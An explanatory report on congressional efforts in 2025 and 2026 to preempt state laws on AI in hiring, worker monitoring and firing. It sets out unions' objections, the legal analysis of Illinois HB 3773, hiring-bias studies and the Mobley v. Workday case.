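# Labor unions and federal preemption of state AI workplace laws

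## What would the 2025 proposals in Congress have done to state rules on AI at work?

American employers use software to rank job applicants, measure the pace of work, set schedules and recommend whom to discipline or dismiss. Congress has passed no law specifically for such software, but several states have, and since May 2025 members of Congress have repeatedly tried to suspend or displace those laws. Labor unions are among the opponents. The AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, has about 65 affiliated unions with nearly 15 million members. It fought the first proposal, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, until the Senate struck it from a budget bill in July 2025. How much workers stood to lose depended on a few lines in the proposals and on how those lines would have interacted with existing employment law.

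### Floors, ceilings and the law of work

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can displace state or local law on the same matter, which is called preemption. Frazier and Thierer (2025), who support the proposed moratorium, explain in their guide *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law or where Congress means to be the only regulator in a field. Congress can also forbid state laws explicitly, which lawyers call express preemption, and the moratorium would have done that. If the wording is ambiguous, courts may presume that Congress did not intend to override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare, though lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption.

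A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states protect workers more, or a ceiling, which does not. Most federal employment laws are floors. The Fair Labor Standards Act sets a minimum wage, and a state may set a higher one. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by employers with 15 or more employees, but it lets states cover smaller ones. The Illinois Human Rights Act covers employers with as few as one employee.

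States have less room to regulate collective bargaining than other parts of employment. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 has no general clause preempting state labor law, but the Supreme Court has read it to preempt much of that law. In *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), the Court barred states from regulating conduct that the Act arguably protects or prohibits. In *Machinists v. Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission* (1976), it did the same for economic pressure tactics, such as refusing to work overtime, that Congress meant to leave unregulated. A state can therefore raise the minimum wage at a private warehouse, but it cannot set its own rules for how the warehouse's workers organize and strike.

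The moratorium set no federal standard for workplace AI, high or low, so it resembled neither arrangement. Frazier and Thierer, who supported it, cite as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, by which Congress stopped certain state taxes on internet commerce without substituting a federal tax. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, thought the analogy imperfect because a tax on online sales affects interstate commerce far more directly than most AI rules do.

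### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into its part of the budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The committee approved the package by 29 votes to 24 on May 14, 2025 (Blair, Ebbink and Lawes, 2025, *Proposed State AI Rule Ban Could Alter Employer Compliance*). The full House passed the bill by 215 to 214 eight days later, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

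Section 43201(c), reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought it unlikely that they would in her memo *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*.

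The important term for workers was "automated decision system", which the bill defined as any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, that produces a score, classification, recommendation or other simplified output in order to "materially influence or replace human decision making". This covers much more than chatbots, including a statistical formula that scores applicants. It also covers a productivity ranking that a manager consults before firing someone, because the system only has to influence the decision materially. The bill applied less directly to rules on electronic monitoring. It would have preempted a limit on cameras that use AI to interpret what they record, but not a limit on cameras that only record.

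The bill then listed what states could go on enforcing:

- laws whose primary purpose and effect was to clear away legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as permits and procurement so as to speed its adoption;
- laws that placed no substantive requirement on the covered systems (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability and so on), unless federal law imposed the requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it in the same manner on other systems with "comparable functions";
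- laws that charged no fee or bond, or only a reasonable, cost-based one that treated AI like its equivalents;
- any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty.

The word "and" joins the first three items, so on a literal reading a state law had to satisfy all three. A civil rights statute would fail that test because its purpose is not to speed the adoption of AI, and the state would have to argue that the statute did not "regulate" AI at all. Frazier and Thierer, like most commentators, treated the items as separate exceptions. Their reading is the one worth testing, because the supporters' assurances to workers depended on it.

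### Illinois HB 3773 as a test

Illinois enacted HB 3773 in August 2024, effective January 1, 2026. It is a hard case because the legislature wrote its AI rules into a general civil rights statute, the Illinois Human Rights Act. AGORA's *Illinois Public Act 103-0804* (2024) contains three substantive rules, which apply to recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and the other terms of a job.

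Under the first rule, an employer commits a civil rights violation by using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on a protected ground. The best argument that this rule would have survived the moratorium is that the same Act already forbids discrimination in the same list of decisions, whatever tool the employer uses. But the moratorium's exception depended on how each requirement treated AI and its equivalents, and this requirement binds only users of AI. Illinois could have replied that the Act as a whole treats a biased algorithm and a biased paper test alike, but that is true only as far as the older prohibition reaches. The older prohibition forbids acting "on the basis of" unlawful discrimination, whereas the AI rule covers effects. The AI rule would therefore have been safe roughly to the extent that courts read the older prohibition to cover unintended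 effects too, in which case it would have added little. Otherwise, it would have created a liability that only AI users bear, which is what the moratorium was meant to stop.

The second rule forbids employers "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". The law firm Seyfarth reads this as a limit on AI tools. On that reading, the rule is a data-handling requirement on AI and would probably have been blocked. The wording could also cover any use of zip codes as a proxy, including by a human recruiter, and a rule that broad would have had a reasonable claim to the exception. However, the subdivision's heading, "Use of artificial intelligence", counts against the broader reading.

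The third rule, a duty to notify employees that the employer is using AI for these decisions, had almost no chance of surviving a moratorium, because employers owe no matching notice when they use an interview panel or a written test. The criminal-penalty exception would not have saved any of the three rules, since HB 3773 creates civil rights violations and no crimes. Even without a moratorium, the notice duty has lacked detail. Seyfarth reported in June 2026 that the state had withdrawn its draft notice rules for further work.

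Most of those who examined Illinois' HB 3773, or laws like it, concluded that the moratorium would probably have blocked them. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rated HB 3773 "likely" to be void because it restricts AI in employment and compels disclosure. That group opposed the moratorium, but MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation and had no such stake, agreed. Its *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) listed bans on AI with discriminatory effects in employment among the laws that the moratorium would "almost certainly" block, and general anti-discrimination laws among those likely to survive. Employment lawyers at Amundsen Davis were a little more guarded, concluding in *AI in Employment-Related Decisions* that the moratorium "could have preempted or frustrated"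 the Illinois law.

The main dispute was over what losing state rules would have meant. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* quotes Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute, who held that civil rights laws were "completely unaffected". The article was inclined to agree about Illinois, where racial discrimination in hiring is illegal with or without an algorithm. Blair and colleagues, who advise employers, likewise warned their clients that Title VII, the Americans with Disabilities Act and existing state workplace statutes would still govern decisions made with AI. The moratorium therefore would not have legalized biased hiring, but these general laws do not replace a notice telling applicants that AI is being used. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her would struggle to bring a claim under them. The coalition letter *Opposition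 to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, which several unions signed in May 2025, made a similar objection about state regulators.

The exception for general laws raises two further doubts. It required a law to treat AI like other systems with comparable functions, but Tech Policy Press' *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* includes the objection that some functions, such as automated screening of thousands of applicants, have no comparable predecessor. The second doubt is whether the exception would have covered a law drafted as Frazier and Thierer advised. They suggested that a state legislature worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" rather than for AI alone. But the bill required equal treatment with systems *other than* automated decision systems, so such a law would still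 have singled out a category the bill protected. To be safe, a state would have had to impose the same duty on paper tests and similar tools.

Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in this setting, and no case law that clarified it much. Employers and states would therefore have had to litigate its meaning.

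### The Senate versions and the vote

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, the Byrd rule lets senators remove provisions from such a bill that are extraneous to the budget. The House had tried to link the moratorium to the budget by attaching it to $500 million for AI systems at the Department of Commerce. On June 5, the Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, proposed a stronger link. Its version would have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42 billion federal fund for internet connections. Haykel noted that this version also dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

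After the change, a state could keep its law by giving up the money, so the pressure depended on how much money was at stake. Cruz later renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and limited the condition to $500 million in new broadband funds, which satisfied the Senate parliamentarian for a time. MultiState observed that a state might well give up a share of $500 million to regulate AI, but was unlikely to give up a share of $42 billion. Democrats argued that the wording still put the $42 billion at risk. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock 2025) treated the effect on existing broadband funds as unresolved.

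Opposition was growing among Republicans too. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to preserve her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against imitation of their voices, and at the end of June she and Cruz produced a compromise. It cut the pause from ten years to five and named several kinds of state law as examples of generally applicable law, including laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) does not mention workplace laws among these additions. To qualify for the exemption, a law now also had to avoid placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI or automated decision systems.

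The AFL-CIO objected to that condition in a June 30 letter to senators. Calemine (2025), the federation's director of government affairs, conceded that five years was shorter than ten but called the amendment "dangerously worse" than the original. Calemine argued that the amendment would make even long-standing common law, the judge-made rules on wrongs such as fraud, negligence and invasion of privacy, unenforceable against AI abuses if it burdened technology companies too heavily. Calemine asked senators to vote instead for an amendment by Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey that would strike the provision.

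The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the amendment as simply adding named examples to an exemption that already covered civil rights law and the common law. Arnold and Bullock agreed with the critics on the main point. They read the burden test as applying to every law on the list, and warned that some general laws, such as those on data protection and facial recognition, might lose an exemption they previously had. They also expected companies to be able to sue to block enforcement. They were less worried than Calemine about the common law, because they thought it unlikely that such a general body of rules would burden AI disproportionately. The letter was therefore right that the amendment narrowed the exemption, but the common law, its chosen example, was the least likely to be affected. The amendment offered no reassurance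 about HB 3773, because rules that apply only to AI are easy to describe as a disproportionate burden on it.

The compromise did not last. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and President Trump signed the budget act without it on July 4. Opposition to preemption was somewhat weaker than that margin suggests. Blackburn, for example, objected to preempting state laws without federal ones to replace them. *State AI Laws Survive the One Big Beautiful Bill* (Copeland and Krawiec, 2025) quotes her as saying that until Congress passed preemptive laws on children's safety and online privacy, "we can't block states from standing in the gap".

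Republican leaders in the House returned to the idea in the autumn. By November 17, 2025, they were considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank. Congress passes this defense bill every year, which attracts sponsors of measures that might not pass alone, and the Byrd rule does not apply to it. But a defense bill ordinarily needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so preemption would have needed Democratic support. The leaders could not get that support, and the final text in December contained no ban on state AI laws. That month, Trump turned to an executive order instead.

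## Why do unions say states must be free to regulate hiring, surveillance and firing by software?

Between May and December 2025, unions sent Congress letters opposing first the moratorium and then its return in the defense bill. Their main argument, which hardly changed, was that software used to hire, monitor and fire people is harming workers, that federal law does not prevent this harm, and that states have begun to act but preemption would remove their laws without replacing them. The evidence of harm is strongest for hiring, and the gap in federal law is widest for firing.

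### Who wrote to Congress

In the AFL-CIO's May letter to the House, *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, Jody Calemine described nurses assigned patients by secret algorithms, warehouse workers monitored in bathrooms, and hiring software that puts whole racial groups at a disadvantage. Because Congress had not acted, Calemine called the states "our last line of defense". Calemine cited no studies for these examples and exaggerated the bill's restrictions by writing that a state could address a problem with AI only by making it a crime. Most commentators read the bill as also sparing generally applicable laws.

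On June 18, the AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 other labor organizations, a few of them the federation's own departments, sent the Senate a similar letter. The signers included the Service Employees, the United Auto Workers, the Steelworkers, National Nurses United, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the NFL Players Association.

Liz Shuler, the federation's president, signed the AFL-CIO (2025) letter of November 20 to House members about the defense bill. On December 3, the American Federation of Teachers, the Transport Workers Union and Working Partnerships USA, a worker advocacy group, wrote to the leaders of both chambers. They gave more space to job losses than the AFL-CIO did, including hundreds of longshore jobs lost to automation at ports. The dockworkers' union, ILWU (2025), had written on November 19 to object that Congress was considering so large a measure hastily and without open debate.

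The Teamsters, who are outside the AFL-CIO, ran their own campaign. Godoy reported for Reuters that the union has more than 1.3 million members and that its president, Sean O'Brien, had spoken at the 2024 Republican convention. He was therefore well placed to address Republicans, and did so in an article on the Fox News website. The article, *'Big, beautiful' bill could give a free pass for Big Tech* (O'Brien, 2025), warned mainly about driverless trucks, delivery drones and automated warehouses. The Teamsters' *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab*, a page for emailing senators, also mentioned worker surveillance and hiring decisions. The union repeated the appeal when the defense bill came up.

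The unions conflated two complaints, that AI replaces workers and that it manages them badly. A law requiring employers to disclose monitoring does not address job losses. Not all of the unions wanted less AI. NewsGuild-CWA (2025), which represents journalists, told senators that it did not oppose the technology and that its members used it.

The AFL-CIO also pointed out in its letters of May, June 18 and November 20 that every state had introduced measures on AI and that about 40 had passed some. That count covers AI laws on any subject, so it doesn't measure how many states protect people at work.

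### Hiring

Steffens and Sanders (2025) made the fullest case for the unions' position in *How Banning State Regulation of AI Harms Workers*, a brief from the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center and the Economic Policy Institute. They warned that hiring software can favor résumés with white- and male-associated names. However, the best evidence of harm comes from a tool that does not read résumés.

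*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model trained on the gameplay of at least 50 current employees then recommends some applicants, and employers usually reject the rest.

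The researchers applied the four-fifths rule, which federal regulators use to detect adverse impact. The rule compares the share of a group that passes a screen with the share of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But federal guidelines apply the test job by job. Of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, 10.6% had an adverse impact on them, and these positions received 26% of all Black applicants' applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for the positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their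 applications would have passed. For Asian applicants, the figure was 29,320.

The study measured harm on a large scale, but a low ratio does not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer can defend a test as necessary for the job. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and many lived outside the United States. Human recruiters did not judge the same people, so the study cannot show that recruiters would have been fairer.

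Bommasani and colleagues also found that, among people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics' models rejected 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. This problem is specific to software that employers share. The researchers found no such excess when they reanalyzed an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Discrimination law offers little to a person if one vendor's models reject them everywhere for reasons unrelated to race, sex, age or disability.

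Tests of how newer language models treat applicants' names do not fit the warning by Steffens and Sanders. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used about 6,000 real job postings to give 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no demographic difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic trait.

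The wording of a job advertisement can still reintroduce bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly gave them candidates' demographic details. Inclusive language led some models to disadvantage white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to disadvantage other candidates. None of the three experiments tested a commercial hiring product, so although they undercut the general claim that AI prefers white men, they do not show that the software employers buy is unbiased.

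Supporters of preemption reply that discrimination law already covers biased software. The main test of that claim is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco against one of the largest suppliers of recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 under Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination. He says employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice is unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.

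In May 2025, the court let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. It found that Mobley had met the standard for this, which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar". In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). The case partly supports the reply, because courts can apply older federal and state laws to AI screening, and a moratorium that spared general laws would probably have still allowed such suits.

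But federal protection is uneven. Lin held in March 2026 that the age discrimination law protects job applicants against disparate impact. HR Dive (2026) noted that Workday had cited contrary decisions by the Seventh and Eleventh Circuit appeals courts. An older applicant in Chicago or Atlanta therefore cannot bring that federal claim. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued in 2025, also makes federal enforcement against disparate impact less likely, though it cannot repeal Title VII or stop private suits.

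Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers decide whom to reject. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the wider class action that the plaintiffs want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the group's members. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

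Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Workday's argument illustrates the case for notice laws, because applicants who cannot find out whether software scored them may be unable to prove that they belong in the lawsuit.

### Monitoring

The AFL-CIO's evidence on surveillance includes its own poll. Shuler described it in April 2026 as a survey of more than 1,200 workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* instead describes it as a poll of 1,164 registered voters, including an extra sample of 364 union members.

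The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports that 7% of respondents with jobs said their employer had disclosed how or when AI was monitoring their work, while 70% said it had not. Of all respondents, 94% thought workers should know. The federation calls this a 10-to-1 gap between what people expect and what employers tell them. However, the 70% may include many people whose employers do not use AI to monitor them and so have nothing to disclose. The poll is good evidence that people want notice, but it does not show how common secret monitoring is or whether monitoring hurts anyone.

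Independent surveys give a better idea of the extent. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) brings several together:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National survey, 2024 | 1,273 US workers | 69% reported some electronic monitoring; 37% reported monitoring of productivity |
| American Job Quality Survey, 2025 | 18,429 US adults who had recently worked for pay | 42% of employees reported that technology monitored their performance at least a little; 17% were unsure |
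| OECD employer survey | Managers in six countries | 90% of US managers reported using software to monitor workers |

Much of this monitoring involves ordinary cameras and device logs, which the moratorium would not have covered, so the figures overstate how much surveillance the fight over AI preemption could have affected.

The evidence that automated monitoring harms workers is weaker than the evidence of how common it is. In the 2024 survey, workers under more intense monitoring more often reported anxiety, injuries and having to work faster than was healthy or safe. These are workers' own reports from a single survey. Employers may monitor more closely in jobs that were already fast and dangerous, such as warehouse work, so the survey does not show that monitoring caused the injuries. Research on individual sectors also links continuous tracking and performance targets to distress and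 injury.

Federal law does not restrict most of this monitoring. Employers may not spy on union organizing, but no general federal statute requires a private employer to tell workers that software is tracking them. Some workers can get protections through collective bargaining. The NewsGuild has more than three dozen contracts that cover AI. In a 2025 Equitable Growth survey of 1,634 union members, about 38% reported at least one contract provision on automated management or surveillance, and more than 40% were unsure what their contract contained. Unions that can bargain over these tools still want state laws because most American workers have no union contract.

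### Firing

The unions mention "algorithmic firing" in their letters but don't describe a case. Shuler gave one example in her April speech, of a worker who reported feeling ill, was told by an AI system to keep working or risk dismissal, and then died. Broadband Breakfast doesn't name the worker or the employer, and its account doesn't provide enough information to check Shuler's view that human common sense would have prevented the death. Steffens and Sanders quote a school bus driver who said that managers used footage from cameras on the bus in personnel matters. This testimony links surveillance to discipline, but the managers still made the decisions.

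A better-documented example comes from a 2019 report in The Verge that Amazon had dismissed roughly 300 workers at a Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in about a year. A lawyer for the company had written that its tracking system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. The case shows that dismissal can be automated on a large scale, but not how many of those dismissals were mistaken.

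The unions' point about federal law is strongest on firing, though their evidence of harm is thin. Most private employment in the United States is at will, so an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. Discrimination law helps if the software singles out a protected group, and labor law helps if the employer is punishing union activity. Neither helps a worker who is fired because of a faulty productivity score. No general federal law entitles her to a human review or even an explanation, so a state rule requiring either would give her a new protection.

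### What the Gallup poll asked

To show public support, Shuler's November letter quoted a Gallup finding that 80% of American adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly. Vigers and Lall give the same figure in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 79% of Republicans took the majority view.

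However, the question referred to "the government", not to states, and Gallup did not explore which rules people had in mind. It reported nothing on workplace rules or on whether federal law should override state law. When it asked who should make rules for companies developing AI, 54% chose the U.S. government. Someone who wanted a single national law to replace all state laws could have given the majority answer to both questions. The poll suggests that the public wants some rules, and so would oppose a moratorium without a federal standard, but it does not show that the public wants states to write those rules.

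### Fifty sets of rules, and slower wages

Businesses usually object to state laws because of the cost of complying with as many as fifty sets of them. An employer that recruits nationally might have to give different notices in different states, and a vendor might have to test one product in several ways. Workday says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software and that each configures it separately, so the number of combinations could be large. Small firms would find this hardest because they have fewer lawyers to share the work.

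But employers already cope with different state minimum wages and discrimination laws. The objection is an argument for one good federal standard, which the moratorium did not include. Steffens and Sanders agree that Congress should set standards, and ask only that states remain free to act until it does.

Local rules can impose costs without protecting many people, which is a more awkward problem for the unions. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers have used their discretion to decide that the law does not apply to them. They also warn that the city's guidance does not distinguish between results for each position and results pooled across positions. Pooling made pymetrics' recommendations look acceptable. Under a law like this, a vendor could pass an audit even if its tool had a clear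 adverse impact in some of its customers' jobs.

Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, objects to the unions' aims more broadly. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*, Atkinson argues that progress often comes from technology that replaces workers, as it did elevator operators. Atkinson says limiting "AI-driven productivity" will slow wage and economic growth, and that unions should instead press Congress for better programs for displaced workers. Seth Harris, a former acting labor secretary, replies in the same article that reducing the risks to workers is reasonable while the effects on jobs remain uncertain.

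Harris does not answer Atkinson's point about wages, which is a strong objection to some of what unions want. A Massachusetts bill that the Teamsters support would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, which would eliminate most of the labor savings. Over time, forgoing such savings leaves an economy with less to pay its workers, although higher productivity does not guarantee them a share. Atkinson's argument is much weaker against rules on hiring, monitoring and firing. Telling applicants that software will score them, or having a manager check a dismissal, takes an employer some time, but the employer can still use the software.

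## Why did unions reject a 2026 draft that would have left workplace laws in place?

After Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, according to Introl's *Federal vs. State AI Law Showdown*. The task force is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department is to identify laws it considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government must still persuade judges that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The order set no rules for employers, but its example of a harmful state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which covers hiring among other decisions.

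On March 20, 2026, the White House followed with a legislative framework recommending that Congress preempt most state AI regulation and leave oversight to existing federal agencies. States would keep some authority over child safety, fraud, zoning and their own purchases of AI. Employment was not on that list, so laws like Illinois' HB 3773 would again have been at risk. The extent of that risk is hard to judge because the framework contained no statutory text.

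Unions responded to both in an April letter to Congress, which the Economic Policy Institute published as *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The institute led the effort with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. The 40 original signers included the AFL-CIO, the Service Employees, the Communications Workers and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). The signers objected that the order was an attempt to block state protections while "offering no federal alternative".

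The signers did want a federal law. They said Congress should set "a floor, not a ceiling" because some states have done nothing. They expected a fixed federal framework to become obsolete as employers adopted new tools. They praised existing bills on civil rights and workplace surveillance but did not specify what the floor should contain. In a related series of briefs, the organizers called for better unemployment insurance. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief in that series, called for more bargaining power, an area where states can do little for private-sector workers.

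### The preemption clause and the layoff notices

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's main rules for companies apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The largest developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and pay licensed organizations to audit them.

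The preemption clause in Section 121 would impose a three-year ban on state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, in the wording quoted by eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The ban would cover both existing and new laws. It would exempt generally applicable laws, common law remedies, and laws on what happens after a company deploys a model, including how others use it.

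*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists "labor and workplace protections" among the general laws that states would keep. The office expects the draft to preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would also replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with a federal version that state attorneys general could help enforce.

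For workers, the most concrete addition was a change to the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. That law requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of certain mass layoffs. If AI was a "substantial factor" in such a layoff, the draft would require the notice to:

- state that AI contributed to the layoff;
- describe the type of AI and how the employer used it;
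- estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to AI;
- explain what the employer did, if anything, to retrain workers first.

Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026) adds that employers who estimated the percentage in good faith would be safe from challenges to their figures. The Labor Department would have 300 days to explain how to decide whether AI was a substantial factor. These notices would give workers and researchers information they now lack, but they would not prevent a layoff or require severance pay. A company that cut jobs gradually and never triggered the WARN Act would not have to give them.

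The draft would also protect whistleblowers who report violations of federal AI law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes this protection as a restriction on AI companies, while Fisher Phillips reads it as covering workers at any employer. Either way, it would not protect someone who reported a breach of a state's AI law unless the same conduct also broke federal law.

### Human review before firing, and the training of a hiring tool

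Suppose a state bars employers from dismissing a worker on software's recommendation until a manager has reviewed the case, a rule like the one in California's SB 947. The rule binds the employer and applies when a worker is dismissed. The employer can comply without changing the model. The rule is therefore a use law, and section 121 would leave it in place.

The 2025 moratorium would probably have blocked the same rule, since employers have no matching duty when a supervisor recommends a dismissal. The draft's exception for laws on the use of AI protects even laws that single out AI, so it avoids the dispute over what counts as generally applicable, and all three rules in Illinois' HB 3773 would survive. Fisher Phillips told its clients that workplace AI laws in Colorado, California, Connecticut and New York City, among others, "would remain fully intact".

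State rules for the companies that build hiring tools would be less secure. The draft would very probably preempt a state rule requiring a vendor such as pymetrics to train its models on a racially representative sample of workers, because that rule would regulate model development.

A duty to test the tool for adverse impact before selling it is harder to classify. The vendor could argue that testing is part of development. The state could reply that it is only setting a condition for offering the product, and the draft leaves such conditions to states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts this kind of difficulty wherever a law requires a company to change how it trains, fine-tunes, tests or designs a model before release. Many state statutes also put duties on both developers and deployers, so courts might have to preserve one part of a statute and strike down another.

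States could avoid much of this trouble by regulating employers instead of vendors. For example, a state could forbid employers to use any tool that has an unjustified adverse impact in a particular job. Vendors would then have to improve their models or lose customers. But this is an imperfect substitute for regulating vendors, who hold the training records and know how the tool works. An employer may lack both the data and the expertise to find the problem.

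### The unions' objections

Randi Weingarten, president of the AFT, and Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, rejected the bill with a "Hard no" in a joint statement. AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* presents their position as echoing the AFL-CIO's. In it, they call the bill a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense and say it would block responsible state laws and give "free rein to a handful of billionaires".

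Weingarten and Nelson did not name a workplace law that the draft would displace. Their complaint about blocked state laws is accurate for laws on AI developers, but not for laws on how employers use AI. "Free rein" is also an exaggeration, since the draft includes mandatory audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. But those rules address catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and would not help a worker who received a faulty productivity score.

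On June 18, more than 100 organizations made a longer case against the draft in a letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The AFT, the Service Employees, the Communications Workers and AFSCME, the union of state and local government employees, all signed, but the AFL-CIO did not. Most of the letter's examples were about AI companies generally: chatbots that harm children, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and weapons. The signers also asserted that AI was already producing biased outcomes in hiring, but cited only a 2018 report about a recruiting tool that Amazon had scrapped.

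The signers' main legal argument was that the line between development and use "falls apart" in practice. They wrote that a company that must stop its model from explaining how to build a bioweapon has to train the model to refuse, so a rule about the model's behavior becomes a rule about its development. They pointed to California's AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots. Critics complained that companies would have to change how they trained their models, even though the bill would have restricted deployment.

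This argument is persuasive for rules on what a chatbot may say, but it fails for the rule on human review before firing, because a manager can comply by reviewing the case. A ban on discriminatory hiring software falls in between, since a vendor might have to retrain its model to keep its customers. But the draft preempts only laws that *specifically* regulate development, and an indirect effect on training would probably not be enough to trigger preemption. The signers were wrong to deny that this language was narrower than earlier proposals. The Future of Privacy Forum, which had its own doubts about the clause, considered it "far narrower" than the moratorium.

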